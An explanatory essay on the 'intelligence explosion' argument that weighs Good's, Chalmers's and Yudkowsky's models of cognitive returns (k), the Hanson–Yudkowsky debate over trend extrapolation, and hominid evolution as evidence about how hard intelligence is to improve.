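# Cognitive returns on intelligence and the case for an intelligence explosion

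## What returns on intelligence are, and why one is the threshold (1965–2013)

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which make further improvements, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. Whether the process could sustain itself depends on the cognitive return on intelligence, or k, which is the ratio of each gain in a system's intelligence to the gain that produced it. The threshold is one because gains continue if each is at least as large as the last, but may die out if each is smaller. Nobody can measure k directly, so researchers have tried to infer it from the growth of the world economy, the evolution of the human brain and the record of computer chess, and more recently from machine-learning experiments and figures that AI companies publish about their own research.

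### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the passage that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it,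 a condition that writers who quote the passage often omit.

The argument has a gap, because every machine in a series could improve on its maker while the total improvement stayed small. A machine might design a successor that is one per cent better, and that successor might manage only a tenth of a per cent. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He started with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator and called the difference between them δ. If every machine in the chain can build one that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers put as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

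Chalmers saw several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may be no better at design. Among the failures that concern the structure of intelligence itself, he took diminishing returns most seriously. In that case, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if these increases continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

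Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, also argued in a symposium on the article that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions already ruled out such a series, since each step had to be at least δ. His reply answers the charge of bad logic but leaves the premise as open as before, and Chalmers conceded that the success of his argument might depend largely on it. To support the premise, he suggested that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. This is suggestive at best, because nobody has a scale that could show the difference was small.

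He also relayed a parody from a teacher at one of his talks. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Good's argument has the same form, so if it fares better than the parody, the reason must be some fact about the design of machines.

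### The fission model

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, expresses the premise as a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms while others escape or are otherwise lost. In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In AI, k is the number of further units of improvement that one unit of improvement enables a system to make.

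Yudkowsky meant the nuclear pile as a simple process to start from, and he said he was not arguing by analogy. He pointed out one large difference, which is that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas a capable agent looks for ways around an obstacle.

The gains form a geometric series. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 units and each later round yields k times the gain of the round before. The totals are then as follows.

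| Rounds | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |

When k is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their sum approaches 50. For any k below one, the limit is the first gain divided by (1 − k). When k is exactly one, each round adds another 10, and the total grows without limit. When k is 1.2, each gain is a fifth larger than the last, and the total grows exponentially.

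Values of k close to one are hard to tell apart at first. With k at 0.99, the total after ten rounds is about 96, and with k at 1.01 it is about 105. Yet the first total can never exceed 1,000, while the second grows without limit. No one could tell from a short run of slightly noisy data which of the two a system was following.

Yudkowsky sketched three regimes and a case for each. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The case for it comes from computer science, where a steady rise in performance may take exponentially more computing power. If so, an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only log(w), and reinvesting that gain raises the result only to log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds leave it there. Under that assumption, millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann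 would accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy.

Yudkowsky's "intelligence combustion" has k slightly above one. It is modeled on the world economy, in which intelligent people have reinvested their discoveries for generations and growth has stayed roughly exponential. Any one AI would be a small addition to an economy of seven billion people, so growth would speed up gradually. Discussion since 2022 has also used "combustion" for a k of exactly one, which gives linear growth. The two diverge over time because linear growth adds the same amount in every round, while Yudkowsky's combustion keeps doubling, however slowly.

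In the "intelligence explosion" proper, k is well above one and the gains return quickly. People have invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself by rewriting its own software or getting more hardware. Yudkowsky favoured this third view, though he described the regimes as points on a spectrum that reduces several independent quantities to one.

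All of this concerns how fast a system could improve if it were trying to. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the process even if k were far above one. Chalmers called such obstacles defeaters and thought the most likely one was a missing or contrary motive.

### When people go on doing research

When k is below one, a system left entirely to itself makes smaller and smaller gains. But human researchers keep adding improvements to AI systems, and each improvement sets off its own dwindling series of further gains, which overlaps with the others. If people contribute 10 units every round, then once the pace has settled, each round's gain equals those 10 units plus k times the previous round's gain, which works out to 10/(1 − k). Feedback therefore multiplies the gains from human research by 1/(1 − k), which is twofold at a k of 0.5 and tenfold at 0.9.

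The Chicago pile of 1942, the first human-made reactor to go critical, behaved similarly as it approached the threshold. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, and each step raised k. Yudkowsky recounts that the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled at a new steady state. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these correspond to the human researchers in the analogy.

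To an outside observer, progress can accelerate dramatically and still be heading for a fizzle. A rise in k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes progress five times as fast, even though k is still below the threshold of one. The rise also takes a while to show, because after ten rounds at 0.9 the pace is only about 6.5 times that of the human contribution alone. If people stopped contributing, the process would continue without them only if k were above one. At a k of 0.9 and a settled pace of 100 units, the next round would bring 90 and the one after it 81, and the process would wind down.

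### Why k does not fix the speed

k counts gains per round, and it contains no information about how long a round lasts. After the six-inch steps Fermi ordered a final pull of twelve inches, and this time the trace did not level off. Yudkowsky gives the value of k at that point as 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes, which makes fourteen doublings and a rise of some sixteen thousandfold.

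The reaction in the pile grew so slowly because a small minority of neutrons came late. Most neutrons come straight out of the splitting atom, and physicists call these prompt. About 0.6 per cent come later, when short-lived products of the fission break down. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, which is below the threshold, so the reaction could grow only once the late ones arrived. A doubling at a k of 1.0006 takes about 1,155 rounds either way, but if the prompt neutrons had reached that k by themselves, each round would have been about 1,200 times shorter and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

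Some improvements to AI also take effect sooner than others. A system that rewrites its own code or rents more servers can use the result soon afterwards, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for somebody to build it. Yudkowsky's "explosion" requires a large k through the fast routes, which he called prompt by analogy with the neutrons. He compared this to investing, where a 1.001-fold return in an hour is far better than a hundredfold return in a year if the owner can reinvest. The hourly return compounds to roughly 6,300-fold over a year.

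Rounds may also get shorter as the process goes on. Chalmers imagined a machine that takes two years to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor builds its own successor in one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. The gain in intelligence stays at 10 per cent per generation, so the acceleration comes entirely from the machines running faster. Chalmers added that physical limits would stop the series well short of infinity.

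### What the units have to be

The value of k depends on the units used to measure improvement, which have not yet been defined. If successive systems score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, the score grows as 1.1 to the power n. The gains are 10, 11 and 12.1, each 1.1 times the one before, so k is 1.1. If improvement is measured by the logarithm of the score, every gain is the same size and k is exactly one. Taking the logarithm again makes the gains shrink, so k falls below one. The machines and their arrival dates are the same in all three cases, so someone who reports an explosion on the first scale and someone who reports a fizzle on the third do not disagree about the facts.

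Chalmers wrote that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He proposed using only measures that agree well enough with an intuitive sense of intelligence. This is hard to apply because we can't tell by intuition whether one machine is twice or four times as intelligent as another. The later paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* therefore treats the choice of a quantity as the first component of any singularity hypothesis, before the claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate.

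A usable scale has to be tied to the research that produces the next system. It could measure the hours of skilled research work a system completes in a day, or the computing power it needs to reach a fixed result. Such units have a meaning apart from the score, and they bear on how soon the next improvement comes. Examination points are not tied to research in this way unless someone shows that higher scores go with faster research. Yudkowsky made a related choice when he set aside, for this purpose, his definition of intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, in favour of forms of growth that relate more directly to observable quantities. Later estimates of r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, use units of this sort.

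A scale of intelligence must also be connected to something people care about. Chalmers avoided the word intelligence and distinguished two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity that matters in its own right, such as scientific reasoning. If G grows by 10% in each generation, it passes a hundred times its starting value in 49 generations. H grows with it only if the two are connected, and Chalmers regarded the strength of that connection as an open question. If programming ability exploded while scientific ability stayed the same, the arithmetic would still hold, but the result would not be the machine Good described.

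### Why k may not be a constant

The geometric series treats k as fixed, but in a real system k probably varies with at least three things.

The return k depends partly on the level of intelligence already reached. Early improvements may be easy and later ones hard, or a system may have to pass some level of competence before it can do useful research. Physical limits must eventually push k below one. Suppose k stays at 1.2 for ten rounds and then drops permanently to 0.8. A first gain of 10 grows to a total of about 260 over those ten rounds and finishes near 466, which is a large but finite explosion. k can also start below one and rise above it. Human research can carry a system through a stretch where k is 0.5 and into one where it is 1.2, so a fizzle at today's level does not rule out an explosion at a higher one. Good's argument depends only on the values of k from about human level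 upwards. Chalmers required no more than this when he restricted the proportionality thesis to a certain class of systems and a limited number of steps.

A k below one guarantees a limit only if k stays at least a fixed distance below one. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink at every step, but the ratio of each gain to the one before it approaches one, and their sum grows without bound, though very slowly.

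Returns also depend on the environment. A player who never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses gains nothing from being more intelligent, while a research laboratory offers much more room for intelligence to help. Even in a laboratory, a very intelligent system may have to wait for an experiment to finish or for more chips to arrive, which reduces the return on extra intelligence. Returns depend on the goal as well. More intelligence soon stops helping a system that has to sort a list of names, but it stays useful for much longer to one that has to cure every known disease. An estimate of k from one task, setting or level of ability may not apply to another, and all the evidence available in 2013 came from settings other than AI systems improving themselves.

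There are two general ways to forecast from such evidence. Taking an outside view means estimating a case from how similar past cases turned out, as when someone predicts when they will finish this year's Christmas shopping from the date they finished last year. Taking an inside view means estimating it from a causal model of the particular case. For k, that is a model of how thinking, computing power and the difficulty of the remaining problems combine to produce the next improvement. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about which view deserved more trust.

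## Extrapolated growth trends against causal models (2008–2013)

Hanson based his outside view on the long-run growth of the world economy. In a post of June 2008 he described history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted four jumps, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by the gaps between them, he thought a fifth was perhaps overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to a month, instead of about every fifteen years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the argument that followed. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

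### Where the doubling time comes from

Hanson (1998) had worked out the forecast in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so De Long inferred it from population. Hanson fitted a few exponential curves to the series and joined each old mode x to the new mode y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The changeover is abrupt when a is large and very slow when a is near zero. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, so industry took over far more gradually.

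| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

The last column divides the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speed-up. The actual economy was doubling only every 15 years because, in this model, the changeover to industry was still under way. The three results agree closely, but this depends on the choice of curve. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the curve used here, and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. One of the three speed-ups also compares the growth of brains with the growth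 of output, which are different quantities.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold over that century. The simple sum model predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late.

Hanson's published range also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) gave a doubling time of one month to four years, and his December 2000 revision gave one "measured in days, not years". His 2008 magazine article, quoted in Econlib (2008), combines a speed-up of 60 to 250 times with a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead, so he seems to have started from the 6.3 years in his model. He was not very confident in the forecast, and told Yudkowsky there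 was a one-quarter to one-half chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains. A firm can buy machines quickly, but skilled workers take decades to raise and train. With ems, anyone who buys a computer can run another copy of a trained worker on it, so the workforce grows as fast as the supply of computers. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first complement human workers, which raises wages, and later replace them, which can make wages fall. A reader commenting on his later post *Testing My Growth Model* quotes the paper's result that world output doubles every 18 months with machine intelligence, compared with every 16 years without it. This causal model gave much slower growth than Hanson's extrapolation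 did.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which concepts a causal model may use. Economists had tried their concepts on many past cases, whereas Yudkowsky relied on his own, such as "optimization power", which few others had adopted. Hanson's rule was to test an abstraction on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He argued that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. A hammer's length and the mass of its head affect how hard it hits, and its colour affects how it looks on a wall. Yudkowsky replied that one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second prediction is possible even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

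Hanson compared self-improving AI to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. This is some evidence against a sudden takeoff from better tools, but weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains.

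### How far the psychological evidence reaches

The term "outside view" comes from a 1993 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Yudkowsky reports research in which people who imagined their Christmas shopping in more detail became more optimistic about when they would finish, and less accurate. Planners with inside knowledge of a project also often made worse predictions than outsiders who had experience with similar projects.

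These experiments are about people's own plans, where the usual error is optimism and there are many similar cases to consult. Self-improving AI resembles farming much less than this year's shopping resembles last year's. Yudkowsky therefore limited the outside view to problems with similar causes, such as one software project after another. At the other extreme, engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before its launch because they knew precisely how each part would behave. For a new kind of event with new causes, he thought neither the outside view nor this kind of detailed calculation could give reliable numbers. He proposed a "weak inside view", which uses a causal model to draw only rough conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side.

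### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's main objection to extrapolating trends comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized the use of the Phillips curve, which shows unemployment falling as inflation rises. It seemed to follow that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But economists had observed the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and allowed for it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasts of a new policy's effects have to start from things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

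Moore's law, in the loose form that computing speed doubles every 18 months, has the same weakness, because human engineers produced the trend. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered off the cuff that superintelligence would keep the law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match. Minds running a million times faster than human ones would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubted they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips.

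### Folding in Moore's law

Folding in means taking a growth curve produced by researchers who think at a constant speed and letting its output speed up the researchers. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and researchers who run on computers then take over. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and so on. The total time approaches 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite.

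The continuous version is a differential equation. Let t be calendar time and y the time that the researchers have experienced, in units chosen so that computing speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, for each unit of y. Human researchers experience time at the ordinary rate, so y = t and speed is e^t. Researchers who run on the computers experience time at a rate equal to computing speed, which gives

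dy/dt = e^y.

If y and t both start at zero, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t). Speed is then 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. One unit of t is 18 months divided by ln 2, so this happens after about 26 months. This is sooner than 36 months because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a complete doubling.

Yudkowsky believes that research would go substantially faster if the researchers ran on the computers they were improving. He does not believe the scenario's dates or its infinity, and he doubts that a real curve would have even roughly this shape before it reached physical limits. He also thinks the scenario has little practical importance, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

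Even that depends on how quickly the problems get harder. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, successive doublings would take 18, 36 and 72 months of thinking. Researchers thinking at speeds of 1, 2 and 4 would then still need 18 calendar months for each. Kurzweil's answer holds only if difficulty grows exactly as fast as thinking speed. The steady pace of past progress does not by itself show how fast difficulty grew. People kept up that pace while thinking at a constant speed, which seems to count against such a steep rise, but chip makers were also constantly adding researchers.

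*When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a critic who points out that Intel already uses its chips to design the next ones, and that no runaway has followed. But people still do part of that work. If they account for half of an 18-month cycle, infinitely fast computers could shorten it only to 9 months. The example is therefore compatible with folding in, but it also means the calculation applies only once computers do nearly all of the work.

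### Competing reference classes and untested models

Kurzweil's reference class was computer chips and Hanson's was economies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. In his 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis". He thought that when everyone finds a different class obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones. He also doubted that farming belonged on Hanson's list. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he argued that a hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as much useful thought, and that farming mattered because it led to writing. Hanson was measuring output, while Yudkowsky was measuring accumulated thought.

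People who agree on the reference class may still disagree about which curve fits it. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0 that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and treats them as one accelerating trend. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* describes the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. Output would then have grown in proportion to its own square, as speed does in folded-in Moore's law. Hanson had tried such a curve, but it fitted worse than his exponentials and reached infinity in 2004. Doubling times stopped falling around 1960, as the essay *1960* (2019) describes. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* counters that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The same history can therefore be read as a sequence of jumps, a continuous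 acceleration or an acceleration that has ended.

Causal models also have a problem, because they rely on quantities such as knowledge and difficulty that nobody observes directly. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and claimed only that progress should speed up. That claim does not determine k, because feedback speeds up research even when k is below one. He wondered whether trend extrapolation or causal modeling had the better record when the two conflicted, but could not think of a historical case.

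Yudkowsky was more confident that Hanson's em economy left out too much. It added more minds but no faster, larger or better-designed ones, and he did not think that any number of chimpanzees could replace a human thinker. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important things, so omitting a factor does not mean judging it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that these omissions would make the forecast predictably too low. This is plausible given only the factors he named, but a fuller model would also include delays, such as waiting for experiments, so the net error could go either way.

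In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expected that within a century or so the economy would double every month or faster. He took archaeological evidence that farming began gradually as support for the model, although this evidence bears on how smooth the transitions were and hardly at all on the next doubling time. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an April 2023 podcast appearance titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong".

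### How the label changed

In the 2008 debate, "outside view" meant forecasting from a reference class. Yudkowsky instead used human evolution and computer science to build a causal model of how returns vary with brain size, computing power and algorithms. Yet in 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge called these arguments outside-view. By then researchers could study large neural networks directly, whereas fossils and chess programs are evidence from other systems.

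The two uses of the term are independent. A causal model can draw on other systems, as Yudkowsky's did, and a trend can come from the systems in question. A scaling law, which relates a neural network's performance to its size, data or computing power, is evidence about the right kind of system, but it is a fitted curve and may fail outside the conditions that produced it. Any trend in AI progress driven by human researchers may likewise fail if AI systems take over the research.

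Evidence from other systems remains useful for questions the newer measurements do not cover. Most of Hanson's output estimates are for roughly the last twelve thousand years, when human brains changed little, whereas human minds improved over the longer course of evolution.

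## Human evolution as evidence about returns (2013 and the replies)

Over about five million years, human ancestors became far more intelligent, while the natural selection that improved them worked in much the same way throughout. Yudkowsky used this history to judge whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. He saw no sign that the difficulty rises steeply. A steep rise would make it harder for an AI to keep k above one. His evidence comes from hominids, which here means humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. His argument has seven steps, and the words in brackets mark whether each step sets a bound or only suggests a direction.

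1. Hominid brains grew about fourfold while ability rose enormously, so the rise did not require a hundred times as much brain. (Bound, on hardware.)
2. Brains grew as their design improved, whereas sharply diminishing returns would have made them shrink. (Direction.)
3. Later improvements did not take much longer than earlier ones. (Direction.)
4. A mutation with a tiny advantage hardly ever spreads, so the advantage per mutation cannot have become tiny. (Bound, on fitness.)
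5. The time from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans is too short to hide an extremely improbable step. (Direction.)
6. Engineers can plan ahead, so improving intelligence should cost them no more than it cost natural selection. (Bound, on difficulty, if the premise holds.)
7. An AI that climbs the same curve, and gets better at climbing as it goes, should speed up. (Direction.)

None of the three bounds is a bound on k itself. Suppose the gain in each round equals a system's research ability divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If ability rises by 10 per cent and difficulty stays level, the next gain is 1.1 times the last, so k is 1.1. If difficulty also rises by 20 per cent, k is about 0.92. Hominid evolution is evidence only about difficulty, because natural selection did not become more effective as the brains it acted on improved. Estimating how much research ability an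 AI gains from being more intelligent requires other evidence.

### Returns on brain size

The brain competes with other organs for energy and uses about 20 per cent of the body's ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. If an extra unit of ATP did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals who used less ATP in their brains and more in their immune systems. The shift would continue until marginal returns were equal, meaning that an extra unit of ATP did as much for survival and reproduction in one as in the other.

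Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's ATP. If more thinking is worth little, the saved energy goes to other organs and the brain shrinks, just as a household with enough light spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, where cheaper lighting leads people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky inferred that better design had made each additional bit of brain more valuable.

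A saving in one part of the brain would not have this effect if enlarging another part required a lot of resources. He illustrates this with meals of one hot dog and one bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit and each later one takes one more than the last. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 of them for the hot dogs. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Hominid brains kept growing, so they probably did not face a bottleneck this severe.

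Brain growth during human evolution depended on two returns, which we cannot measure separately from fossils. The cognitive return on brain size is the extra thinking that a larger brain makes possible, and the fitness return on cognition is the number of extra descendants that better thinking brings. One can be high while the other is low, as with von Neumann, who had only one child. Selection acts on the two combined, so brain growth shows that neither was close to zero, but not how large each one was.

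The growth of hominid brains doesn't show that their design improved first. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggesting that hominids needed larger brains to handle larger social groups. Group living could have raised the fitness return on cognition, making brains grow even without a change in design.

The fourfold figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky used it against models in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more computing power. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, and if each doubling closed half the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the history would fit a logarithmic law. Distinguishing that law from one with higher returns would require a measure of the gap's size, which nobody has.

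Differences in brain size among people today are weak evidence about cognitive returns. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that correlation. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average, and none of them is superintelligent.

One objection is that the width of the birth canal stopped brains from growing further. If so, the returns could still have been high when growth stopped, and an AI would not face the same limit. Yudkowsky accepted that difficult births would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. He doubted that humans are right at the limit, because some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, and because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concluded that there has been no strong selection for larger brains very recently.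 That might mean that extra thinking stopped being useful, or that larger brains stopped producing more of it.

The shares of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence due to brain size and brain design may also need revising. Yudkowsky thought most of the difference was in design, since selection can change an organ's size quickly and enlargement alone should have taken much less time. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel had argued in 2009, from counts of brain cells, that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. Her argument attributes more of the difference to size, which corresponds to hardware, and less to design, which corresponds to algorithms. The return on hardware would then be larger, because a fourfold increase would account for much more of the difference. However, cell counts leave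 out how the neurons connect, so they cannot show that an enlarged chimpanzee brain would think like a human one. The slow pace of evolution doesn't prove that design mattered more either, because a shortage of food could have delayed a larger brain even if it was simple to grow.

### The pace of improvement

Yudkowsky compared two intervals in the fossil record. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million passed between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each step had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second would have lasted 32 million years.

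The obvious objection is that palaeontologists chose where to put the names, so the second step may have been a much smaller improvement than the first. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no precise answer, but pointed to preserved tools, campfires, the shape of the throat and a graph of brain size over time, which he thought showed steady or mildly accelerating progress. This is good evidence against a tenfold slowdown, but a slowdown of a third would be hard to see in it.

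He also argued that if returns diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees should have reached simple word strings during the long time hominids took to get from there to full grammar. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has taken over from the rest. The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that they were under similar selection for language, which is doubtful. It also leaves out extinct species such as Neanderthals, who were close competitors.

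A more serious problem is that selection on brains probably grew stronger. Once hominids relied on intelligence to survive, differences in intelligence mattered more in the competition between them. If intelligence rose equally in two periods of the same length, but selection on it was twice as strong in the second, the gain per year would stay the same. The gain per unit of selection, which is what matters for returns, would halve.

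Yudkowsky agreed that this adjustment lowers the estimate, and thought it mostly cancelled the apparent acceleration, leaving returns roughly constant. He also doubted that selection could have accomplished thousands of times more than before, because human brains have much the same anatomy as chimpanzee brains. Strong selection can favour many independent mutations at once, but a mutation that helps only in the presence of another cannot spread until the other is common. This limits how many such mutations can spread one after another in a few hundred thousand generations.

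### What a mutation needs in order to spread

The most quantitative part of the argument comes from population genetics. Let s be the fitness advantage of a new mutation, so that its carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. The chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone is about 2s. If it does, the expected time is about

2 ln(N)/s generations,

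where N is the size of the population. Biologists call this outcome fixation. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent, so about 94 such mutations in every hundred disappear despite being useful. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, and twice that divided by 0.03 is about 768 generations.

The table shows the results for smaller advantages, assuming 25 years per generation. The last column gives the number of mutations that could have spread one after another between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

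| Advantage s | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years needed | Successive fixations in 1.8 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 19,000 | 94 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 | 192,000 | 9 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 76,753 | 1.9 million | 0 |

If the advantage of a typical improvement had fallen a hundredfold from 3 per cent, no new mutation would have had time to spread through the population. If it had fallen tenfold, about nine could have spread one after another. The limit on how far the advantage could have fallen is therefore strict if human intelligence needed dozens of improvements that each depended on the last, but loose if most of them could spread at the same time.

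Falling returns would also have slowed progress disproportionately. A new mutation that adds s to fitness has a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so its expected contribution is 2s². If s falls to a tenth of its value, the expected contribution falls to a hundredth. With a constant supply of useful mutations, hominid evolution would have slowed a hundredfold, but the fossils show no slowdown like that.

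The supply of useful mutations may not have been constant. Yudkowsky discusses a 2007 claim, based on molecular evidence, that human genetic change has been up to a hundred times faster since farming began. He writes that even this would not allow returns per mutation to have fallen significantly. But the formula allows a larger fall than he does, because a hundredfold increase in useful mutations could make up for a tenfold fall in the advantage of each. Farming began only about 400 generations ago, however, which is too late to explain how *Homo erectus* became modern humans. Many of the recent changes also probably concern milk, wheat and skin colour rather than intelligence.

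The calculation sets a minimum for the fitness return on each mutation, but the cognitive return could still have fallen. This might happen through sexual selection. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, someone who is only slightly cleverer may have many more children, so a tiny cognitive gain can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky accepted that, to the extent this occurred, human evolution is weaker evidence about AI, since a slight lead brings no such advantage to a machine working on a scientific problem. Anything else that made intelligence more valuable, such as the growth of social groups, would have the same effect. He thought only a strained reading of the record could yield strongly diminishing returns, but the size of the correction remains unknown.

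### Language, culture and other one-time gains

Unlike chimpanzees, people have been to the Moon. But people also far outnumber chimpanzees and have language. The more of the difference in achievement is due to numbers and language, the less is due to better brains.

Language lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned. A species can acquire that ability only once, so an AI more intelligent than people might get no comparable gain. Yudkowsky worked through several replies and counterreplies to this argument. Language may be only a small step toward fully shared knowledge, since AIs could copy whole skills from one to another, while people have to teach them. Yet that first step may bring most of the benefit. A thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share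 a little. The printing press is some evidence against this, because it arrived long after speech and writing and seems to have brought even larger returns.

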